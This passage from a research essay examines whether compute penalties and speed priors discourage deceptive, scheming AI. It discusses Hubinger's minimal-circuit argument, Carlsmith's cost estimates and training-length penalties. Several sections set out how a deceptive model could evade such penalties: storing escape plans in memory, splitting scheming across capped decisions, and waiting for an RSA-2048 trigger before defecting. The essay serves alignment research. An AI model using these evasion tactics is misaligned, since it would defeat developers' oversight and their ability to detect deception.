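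The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced one square's values in one layer with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. They were most interested in the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's values in the tenth layer had an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Measured in log-odds, this was more than three times the largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands.

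They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the square of this later move to the square of the first move. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, would have reduced a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the later move from the network's internal values with 92 percent accuracy.

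This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions. The tests followed only the best line, so they don't establish that the network compares different lines of play, which would be closer to the search that defines a mesa-optimizer. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. How it does this varies greatly with the position.

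The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It concluded that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain both search and stored habits, and finding the search doesn't show which of them controls the output.

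Leela's network runs the same 15 layers on every position, so its layer and FLOP counts are the same whether or not it looks ahead. Hubinger and colleagues may have been right that a strong chess network has to learn some search, but here training has fitted that search into a computation of fixed size, so a penalty on additional steps has no effect.

### Training a model to stop writing its reasoning

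Another way to move computation is to train a language model to answer without writing out the steps between the question and its answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to write out their working. They then deleted the working a few tokens at a time, from the beginning, and continued training after each deletion until only the question and answer remained.

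With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy. It was 11 times faster than when it wrote out its working, which took 246 tokens, and almost as accurate. The same model trained directly on questions and answers got only 29 percent right with four-digit numbers and practically none with longer ones. The model therefore needed the written working to learn the multiplication procedure, even though it no longer had to write it out afterwards.

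Removing the working took a lot of training. For seven-digit numbers, the working was 148 tokens long, and the schedule deleted eight tokens per pass through 808,000 examples, which took about 19 passes. If training on a token takes three times the computation of generating one, the deletion stage used as much computation as generating nearly 5 billion tokens. Each later multiplication saves 148 tokens, so it would take about 32 million multiplications to save as much computation as the deletion stage used. Deleting sixteen tokens per pass would have halved the number of passes, but it gave worse results.

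Not all reasoning fits into the forward passes that remain. On eleven-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small couldn't absorb all the steps, though a partly trained version got over 70 percent right and ran four times as fast as writing out every step. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral 7B scored 51 percent without written steps, compared with 38 percent when it was trained without them from the start and 68 percent when it could write them.

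*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides a theoretical counterpart, using the task of telling whether the number of 1s among $k$ of the input bits is odd. A written solution combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes $k - 1$ steps in $\log_2 k$ levels (15 steps in four levels when $k = 16$). The training schedule removes these steps in growing groups that match the levels, and the trained transformer gives the answer without generating them.

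However, this method replaces each removed step with a zero instead of shortening the sequence. The network still processes the same number of positions, but in parallel. A penalty on generated tokens would fall sharply, while FLOPs would stay about the same. Deng and colleagues did shorten the sequence, so FLOPs also fell in their experiments.

In all of these studies, the researchers moved search into the weights through the training data or schedule, not through a compute penalty in the loss. The results show what training can store in the weights, but not how often a penalty alone would lead gradient descent to store it.

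### The fastest search may not find the fastest program

Some search will probably remain at run time, since training can't prepare a network for every new situation. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that a penalty on the whole computation gives no guarantee about what such a search finds.

Suppose a network must learn a new task from a few examples each time it runs, so it searches for a suitable model and then uses it. One search takes $10^6$ steps and finds a model that runs in 1,000 steps. A more thorough search takes $10^7$ steps and finds one that runs in 100. If the network uses the model once, the totals are 1,001,000 and 10,000,100 steps, so the penalty favours the first search, even though its model is ten times slower. The thorough search would have the lower total only if the network used the model more than 10,000 times.

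Suppose that 10 of the slower model's 1,000 steps check whether training is over. Removing them would save about 0.001 percent of the total. But the outer training process can't delete these steps directly, because the model doesn't exist until the search finds it. It would have to make the search reject models that run this check, which could easily take more than 10 extra steps.

Hubinger turns this into a formal argument. He assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average performance works by searching for a policy and running it. He also assumes that the policy it finds is deceptive on at least one of these tasks. He then merges the tasks into one, where each episode starts in one of the original tasks and stays there. Average performance on the merged task equals average performance on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one for the merged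 task. It behaves deceptively whenever an episode starts in a task where the policy it finds is deceptive.

A commenter pointed out that this proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It requires only that the smallest circuit for the set is deceptive on at least one task. It doesn't use any property of deception either, so the same proof would work for any other property a circuit might have. The converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set of tasks. The commenter concluded that the proof shows two open problems are equivalent.

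Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that the search makes the proof's assumptions plausible. If the fastest way to handle many tasks is to learn a model for each, and the learning favours simple models, then one of those models may well be deceptive. The formal part therefore adds little, and the conclusion depends on whether the fastest circuit searches. Rohin Shah objected that the circuit would contain the search's result instead, which amounts to claiming that amortization would be complete. The chess results partly support this, since training replaced much of the search but not all.

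In another counterexample, which involves no search over policies, a circuit has to predict what a person would say after thinking for a given number of time steps, up to some maximum. The obvious design simulates the person one step at a time and selects the answer from the requested step. A smaller circuit omits the selector and always gives the answer from the last step. The two circuits agree throughout training if the simulated person chooses not to change their answer during the extra steps whenever the question might come from training. On other questions, the person can use the extra steps differently. The penalty on size therefore favours the smaller circuit, which the simulated person can exploit.

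Hubinger leaves open whether a penalty on computation could still be part of a solution. He expects the problem to arise in realistic training, because a model can learn a learning algorithm even when its task isn't explicitly about learning.

### Passing the bias on to the inner search

Hubinger calls the missing step "forwarding the guarantee", which means getting the inner search to favour fast models as the outer search does. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2022, and each has serious problems.

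One approach is to require that a circuit have the shape of a tree, with each gate's output going to only one other gate. The parts for different tasks then can't share gates, so each part of the smallest circuit has to be minimal for its own task. Otherwise, a smaller replacement would shrink the whole circuit. But a tree-shaped circuit has to recompute intermediate results each time they are used. If each of 20 stages uses the previous stage's result twice, the circuit needs about a million copies of the first stage. The restriction on sharing might also prevent the circuit from learning general rules.

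A second proposal starts from the cost of the inner search. If the search generates $n$ candidate models, with $m$ steps to generate each, $f$ to run it and $l$ to score it, and the chosen model then takes $f^*$ steps, the total is

$$n(m + f + l) + f^*.$$

With 10,000 candidates and values of 100, 1,000 and 100 for $m$, $f$ and $l$, the search takes 12 million steps. The chosen model's 1,000 steps are less than 0.01% of the total. The proposal is to give the network a tool for testing candidates and count the tool's steps much less in the penalty, so that the chosen model makes up a larger share of it. But even if testing didn't count at all, generating the candidates would still take a million steps. The penalty would then favour models that are quick to generate, which probably means simple ones. A network could also run other computation through the tool to reduce its penalty.

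A third approach lets the network either answer directly or write a program to answer, and penalizes only the program that finally runs. If the network has seen the question, it can work out the answer without penalty and then write a program that just prints it, which is again amortization, on the scale of a single question. If the network hasn't seen the question, it has little basis for choosing a suitable program.

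An inner search that runs many programs in parallel and accepts the first to succeed might also favour fast models without any such arrangement. But if it divides its time as universal search does, its bias towards speed is only logarithmic and would barely penalize a small amount of scheming.

A more practical idea relies on whoever judges the network's answers. If the judges know that searching under a compute penalty produces safer models, they should trust predictions from such a search more than those from an ordinary one. Training on their judgements would then encourage the network to use the safer search internally. This would require a penalized search that is safe and works about as well as an ordinary one, and nobody has shown that such a search exists.

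### Stored goals and plans

Amortization weakens the argument that deception takes extra steps, because a model doesn't have to repeat its scheming if the weights already contain the conclusion. Suppose a deceptive program takes 100,000 more steps per query than an honest one, because it has to work out that it should behave well for now. At a penalty of 0.001 per step, deception adds 100 to the penalty for each query. If training stores the conclusion and the program needs only 10 steps to check whether it still applies, deception adds only 0.01, so the pressure against it is 10,000 times weaker.

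If the two programs are otherwise identical, Levin complexity puts the deceptive one at a disadvantage of at least 6.7 bits, whether it repeats its scheming for every query or stores the conclusion. Repeating the scheming multiplies the running time by 101, which adds 6.7 bits. Storing a 1,000-bit plan adds 1,000 bits and almost no running time. A compute penalty, by contrast, doesn't count the length of the stored plan.

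A stored conclusion resembles the fixed "yes" that Christiano, in *Open question*, imagined in place of a daemon's reasoning. An unconditional "yes" removes the deception, but a stored "yes" with an exception is dangerous. In the comments on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger describes a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Finding the factors is far beyond any known computer, but checking them takes a single multiplication.

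A compute penalty still favours the unconditional "yes", because it saves the check. But the saving is tiny, and gradient descent may not find a path to it. Nothing in the training loss favours keeping the exception, since its condition never occurs in training. The multiplication models of Deng and colleagues kept their skill after losing the written steps because the training loss required right answers throughout. The loss doesn't preserve the exception in this way, so the exception might disappear when training compresses the reasoning, or survive because removing it gains so little.

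Using a goal takes just as little computation once the weights contain it. This helps an honest model, as Shavit argued, but it helps a model with a different objective equally. A penalty on run time favors neither objective if both take the same number of steps to retrieve.

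## Charging per decision, per episode or on average

How much a model saves by storing a plan depends on the span over which a penalty counts computation. An agent may make hundreds of decisions in one episode, each a single output or action. Let $T_d$ be the number of computational steps the agent spends on decision $d$. Engineers can restrict this computation in four ways.

| Rule | Form |
|---|---|
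| Cap on each decision | $T_d \le B$ |
| Charge on each decision | Subtract $\lambda T_d$ from that decision's reward |
| Charge on the episode total | Subtract $\lambda \sum_d T_d$ from the episode's reward |
| Charge on the training average | Add $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ to the loss, averaging over training inputs |

A flat charge per step adds up to the same total whether it is applied to each decision or to the whole episode. At $\lambda = 0.001$ per step, an episode of 500 decisions with 10,000 steps each loses 5,000 units of reward. But only charging per decision gives the training procedure information about which decisions took many steps.

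Dividing the episode's total steps by the number of decisions would let an agent lower its penalty by adding trivial decisions. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions of 10,000 steps each. If it adds 90 decisions of 100 steps each, its average falls from 10,000 steps to 1,090, although its total rises from 100,000 to 109,000.

### Maximum cost and average cost

In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Colognese distinguishes two kinds of speed prior. A "max speed prior" favours the program whose maximum computation on any one input is lowest, and an "average-case speed prior" favours the program that uses the least computation on average. He prefers the average-case prior because a program judged by its maximum can have spare computation on easy inputs.

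Suppose nine tenths of the inputs need 1,000 steps and the rest need 10,000. A cap has to allow 10,000 steps, so a deceptive program can spend up to 9,000 steps scheming on every easy input without exceeding the cap. With a charge on average steps, 500 steps of scheming on each easy input would raise the average from 1,900 to 2,350 and the penalty by 24 percent.

Many practical limits are caps, such as the number of layers in a standard network or a hard limit on response length. *Musings on the Speed Prior* matches circuit depth to the maximum number of steps, and notes that penalizing depth alone, to avoid the problem with double descent, means no longer penalizing the average number of steps. Colognese's argument depends on penalizing the average. Early exits and loops offer a solution because they let depth vary from one input to the next.

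An average charge barely penalizes long computation on rare inputs. If a program schemes for 20,000 steps on one input in 20,000, its average rises by only one step, whereas a cap of 10,000 steps would prevent that scheming. The average also covers only training inputs, while a cap built into the architecture still applies after training. A developer could use both an average charge and a cap.

### Carlsmith's estimate

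Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes several kinds of extra reasoning that deception could add to a decision. A deceptive model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal and check whether the time has come to escape or take over. It might also undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding backdoors in code, but this is optional.

To estimate how much computation the reasoning about training uses by itself, he imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the reasoning takes ten steps and must finish before the model can start on the task, it uses about 0.1 percent of the computation that could have gone into the task.

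Carlsmith compares this extra time with the space a deceptive model might save by having a simpler goal. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty would take at most a millionth of a trillion-weight model's parameters, or 0.0001 percent. The extra time is a thousand times larger as a percentage, and he guesses that it matters more. But a percentage of steps and a percentage of weights are not directly comparable, and nobody knows how much extra time a given saving in weights would offset during training. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and doubts that it applies to models with recurrence, parallel reasoning or memory.

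Memory matters because the model can derive its conclusion once and read it back later. If deriving it takes $s$ steps, reading it takes $r$, and an episode has $D$ decisions of $T$ steps each, the share of the episode's computation is

$$\frac{s + rD}{DT}.$$

With $s = 10$, $r = 1$, $D = 500$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this is 510 steps out of five million, or about 0.01 percent. More decisions would hardly lower it further, because each decision still uses one of its 10,000 steps to read the conclusion. Memory makes a bigger difference when the scheming takes longer. A 1,000-step derivation would take up 10 percent of the episode's steps without memory, but only 0.03 percent with it.

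Hubinger notes that a deceptive model can cache its developers' objective in the same way, so the speed penalty applies only to looking it up.

Memory also makes a cap on each decision easier to evade. A model that needs 1,000 steps of scheming can do two in each of 500 decisions and save its progress between them. Each decision stays within the cap as long as the task itself uses at least two steps fewer than the cap allows. A penalty on the episode's total compute would still count all 1,000 steps.

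### What a stored conclusion doesn't save

Carlsmith points out that some of the reasoning may need repeating. The conclusion "do well in training" can hold for a whole episode, but whether an opportunity to escape has arisen can change from one decision to the next. If checking takes 50 steps each time, it uses 0.5 percent of the episode's computation, about fifty times as much as the stored conclusion does.

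Developers can make it harder for a deceptive model to check whether it is time to act. Carlsmith compares such a model to someone deciding when to start a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep setting traps. Colognese expects tests for deception to strengthen a speed prior, since a deceptive program has to spend computation avoiding detection. A model could avoid this computation by waiting for an unmistakable signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Carlsmith objects that such a signal might not come before the model has helped its developers close off its chances of escape.

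A stored conclusion also takes up space. Carlsmith thinks it starts to resemble a goal that the weights represent, so a bias towards simplicity may disfavour it, though this might not apply to a conclusion stored in external memory. Training might also remove the goal that led to the conclusion but keep the conclusion itself, because it produces good behaviour.

His last reservation, which applies to the whole estimate, is that training would have to be very sensitive to favour one model over another for a saving of 0.1 percent. The size of a model's scratchpad, or how early its developers stop training, could easily matter more. With memory, the saving in the example is ten times smaller.

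Memory that lasts across episodes weakens the penalty further. Suppose each episode takes about five million steps, and in one of them a model spends 100,000 extra steps on a plan and writes it to a file that it can open in the next 10,000 episodes. The plan adds 2 percent to the computation of the first episode, but averaged over all the episodes it adds only about ten steps per episode, plus the time for reading the file. If the penalty is per token, even the reading may go unpenalized, because token penalties usually count only the tokens a model writes. Clearing the memory between episodes would force the model to derive the plan again or keep it in its weights.

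### Dividing a response's penalty among its tokens

Token penalties raise another version of the units problem, because an engineer usually penalizes a whole response but training adjusts the probability of each token. Pan and colleagues distinguish between rewards given at the end of a response, at the end of each reasoning step, and at every token. If the only reward comes at the end of the response, the training procedure has to spread it over all the tokens.

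GRPO, the popular procedure described earlier, averages over the tokens in each response and then over the $G$ responses to the question. Leaving aside the limits it puts on large updates, a token in response $i$ gets the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,n_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the response's advantage and $n_i$ is its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this favours short responses among the right ones and long responses among the wrong ones. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 200-token response gets −0.005 before the division by $G$, and each token of a 2,000-token response gets only −0.0005. The model can therefore reduce the push against each token by writing longer wrong answers, even though the reward itself doesn't mention length. They found the same division in several popular implementations of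 PPO, an older procedure, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it.

The division also changes an explicit token penalty. Suppose every response is right, the charge is $\lambda$ per token and the average length is $\bar n$. If we leave out GRPO's other division, by the standard deviation, a response's advantage is $\lambda(\bar n - n)$. Each of its tokens then gets

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\bar n}{n} - 1\right)$$

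before the division by $G$. However long the response, the push against each token never exceeds $\lambda$, whereas the push in favour of a short response has no such limit. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and an average of 2,000 tokens, each token of a 500-token response gets +0.0003, and each token of a 20,000-token response gets −0.00009. Training therefore pushes harder towards the tokens of short successes than away from those of long ones.

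How much this bias matters in practice is less clear. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers to only 100 school word problems grew slightly, from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while right answers stayed at about 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO wrote longer responses when it was wrong, but hard questions might cause both the length and the errors. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) has more direct evidence from a simpler training method, which produced longer outputs when the model learned from both right and wrong responses than when it learned only from right ones.

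*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on GRPO is modest because right and wrong responses usually offset each other within an update. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related procedure that accepts or rejects updates for whole responses.

Liu and colleagues remove the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation. This makes the gradient noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Another procedure, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that the relative weight of right and wrong responses then depends on their lengths. In a group with one right response of 1,000 tokens and one wrong response of 3,000, the wrong one gets three quarters of the weight. Giving every response equal weight avoids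 this, but each token in a long response then counts for less again.

### Charging some steps more than others

A penalty on the whole response charges a useful calculation as much as a pointless repetition. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore calculate one penalty for the response and divide it unequally among its steps, which are stretches of about 350 tokens. The target length $n^*$ is the median length of the right responses to the question. A longer response of $n$ tokens gets the penalty

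$$P = \lambda\,\frac{n - n^*}{n^*}.$$

After each step, the method measures the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. If step $k$ raises it by $g_k$, the step's share of the penalty is proportional to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how unequal the shares are. For example, if the target is 700 tokens and a response has three steps of 350 tokens each, the total penalty is 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$. If $\tau = 1$ and only the last step changes the log-probability, raising it by 1, the first two steps get penalties of 0.21 each and the last gets 0.08.

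The method also rewards steps that raise the probability above its previous best. In the table, accuracy and length are averages over five mathematics tests for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Charge on the whole response, no reward for progress | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Reward for progress, no charge | 52.5% | 5,726 |
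| Reward for progress, fixed charge on every step | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Reward for progress, penalty divided evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Reward for progress, penalty divided by progress | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Li and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in the second row to penalizing the response as a whole. But that version also lacked the reward for progress, and using that reward with no penalty was enough to reach 52.5 percent. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and they show that distributing the same penalty by progress instead of evenly cut tokens by a quarter and left average accuracy unchanged. The fixed penalty on every step, which most resembles a flat compute penalty, shortened responses the most but did badly on the hardest questions, scoring 25.2 percent on AIME 2024 compared with 33.9 percent for the full method.

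Charging by progress comes close to Colognese's definition of misbehaviour as computation that contributes nothing to performance. If a model wrote out a plan to deceive its developers, the plan would presumably not raise the probability of the right answer, so those steps would get the largest share of the penalty. However, the process signal applies only when the final answer is right, and scheming in a response shorter than the target length would incur no length penalty.

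*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) varies the penalty by the kind of work a passage does. A small classifier labels each passage as reasoning, calculation, revision of the approach, or a combination. Passages labelled only as reasoning get 0.9 times the usual penalty, calculation and revision get the full penalty, and passages that repeat an earlier sentence exactly get 1.1 times the usual penalty. A passage that combines reasoning and calculation gets the average of their multipliers, 0.95.

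With these adjustments, average length fell to 6,963 tokens, 3 percent below the 7,188 tokens from the same training without them, while accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. The share of questions that the model got right at least once in sixteen attempts rose from 86.1 to 87.7 percent. Raising only the penalty for repetition had almost no effect, so the labels seem to matter. But the penalties changed very little. For a correct response that fills half of the available length, the usual penalty is 0.05 per affected token, and the reduction for reasoning lowers it to 0.045.

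### Charging more for questions the model can solve

Penalties can also vary from one question to another. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduces the Adaptive Length Penalty, which scales with how often the model solves the question during training. If the penalty per token is proportional to that rate, it is fifteen times as large for a question the model solves in 15 of 16 attempts as for one it solves once. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) applies its penalty only when accuracy within the group of responses reaches a threshold. With eight responses and a threshold of 75 percent, the length penalty would apply if six were correct but not if five were.

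*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a length penalty with a maximum length. The penalty is adjusted for difficulty and applies only to correct answers, comparing each one's length with the average for correct answers to the same question. A response that exceeds the maximum length gets a reward of −1, which is lower than the reward for an ordinary wrong answer.

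These designs penalize computation most heavily on easy questions, where a cap leaves the most spare computation. The penalty is small on hard questions, so they do least to discourage unnecessary reasoning there. The penalty for the same question also changes as the model learns. It may be almost zero at the beginning of training and heavy at the end, so it no longer corresponds to a fixed prior over networks.

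### Charging agents for tool calls

Engineers often penalize an agent's tool calls, such as web searches or code runs, instead of its tokens. Calls are easy to count, but they use different amounts of compute. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the result of a call stays in the model's context and is processed again on every later turn. Without a cache of earlier computation, fetching a 2,000-token page on the first of ten turns adds 18,000 tokens for the model to process, while fetching it on the ninth adds 2,000.

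They examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools, and judged that 68 percent of all the calls were removable. Their method charges for calls relative to a budget $B$, which another model estimates for each task before training. The cost is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - \text{share of the needed evidence found}).$$

One call therefore costs a third of the budget if $B$ is 3 and a tenth if $B$ is 10, and a repeated call costs twice as much. The last term prevents the agent from saving calls by not looking for evidence. For a right answer, the reward is

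$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1 - u)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls. With $\gamma = 1$ and all the evidence found, an agent that stays exactly on budget gets 1. Three calls too many reduce this to 0.62 when the budget is 3 and to 0.85 when it is 10. A right answer always gets more than 0.5 and a wrong one always gets less, however few calls it uses.

Users can ask for low or high effort, and training penalizes calls more heavily at low effort. The table gives success rates and average numbers of calls on GAIA.

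| Weights | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

For the 9-billion-weight model at low effort, 58.5 percent of the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call cap, almost all of which had failed. But the judging model had labeled about a fifth of the eliminated calls as necessary. On 2Wiki, whose questions mostly need only two linked facts, the same model's success rate fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent.

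The budget stays fixed because a target that follows the agent's behaviour can keep falling. An earlier method, OTC-PO, compares each attempt with the successful one that used the fewest tool calls. When Ye and colleagues trained their largest model with it, the average eventually fell to 0.01 calls per attempt, though the smaller models didn't collapse. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that if a strong penalty begins early in training, the agent may learn to avoid tools before it learns what they are good for.

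Other designs also use the agent's best result as the target. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes only calls beyond the fewest that have ever produced a good answer to the same question. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reward of $e^{-\alpha(n - n_{\min})}$ for $n$ calls, and lowers $n_{\min}$ when the agent finds a solution with fewer calls. A lucky guess can set an unreasonable standard, because an agent that once answers correctly without any calls is penalized for every later call on that question.

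*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead sets a budget that grows with the number of calls in a reference solution, and penalizes an agent only for exceeding it. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about nine points, so penalizing excess calls can improve performance as well as save computation.

*ToolCUA* (2026) penalizes the length of a whole task. It trains agents to operate a computer by clicking, typing or calling tools. A successful agent gets a bonus if it takes fewer steps than the average for its group, and its reward decays exponentially as it takes more. This encourages the agent to use tools, since one tool call can replace many clicks. Training still has to divide credit for the result among actions of very different lengths. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) adds corrections for individual actions. It averages each correction over the action's tokens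 and then sums over actions, so a long action doesn't dilute it.

A count of calls or actions leaves out the computation inside each one. A call that runs a billion steps of code counts the same as one that adds two numbers, and an agent can reason at length between calls without raising the count. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, token use fell along with calls, but the reward didn't require this.

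### What counts as one run

A speed prior penalizes the running time of one program that prints one output. Its definition includes no decisions, episodes or training distribution, so anyone who applies it to an agent has to decide what counts as a run. This choice doesn't change the total if the penalty is a fixed amount per step, since the steps of separate runs add up, but it matters a great deal if the penalty is logarithmic.

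In the earlier example of 500 decisions of 10,000 steps each, ten steps of scheming before each decision would add 5,000 steps in total. If the whole episode is one run, the time term is the logarithm of about five million, and the scheming adds 0.0014 bits. If each decision is a separate run, the time term is the sum of 500 logarithms, and the scheming adds 0.72 bits. A flat per-step penalty counts 5,000 extra steps in both cases.

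The choice also affects whether storing the conclusion is worthwhile. Suppose storing it adds 50 bits to the program and shortens each decision by nine steps, after allowing one step to read it. If the decisions are separate runs but the program's length counts only once, storage lowers the score after about 38,500 decisions. If they form a single run, storage never lowers the score, because the time term falls by at most 0.0013 bits however many decisions there are.

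Charging for a single run is closer to the original theory. Schmidhuber treated the whole history of the universe as the output of one program, and Filan and colleagues' loss bounds apply to one growing sequence. By that standard, an agent's run would include every episode over which its memory lasts. Most token penalties, however, cover only one response, and Carlsmith's 0.1 percent figure is for a single pass through a network.
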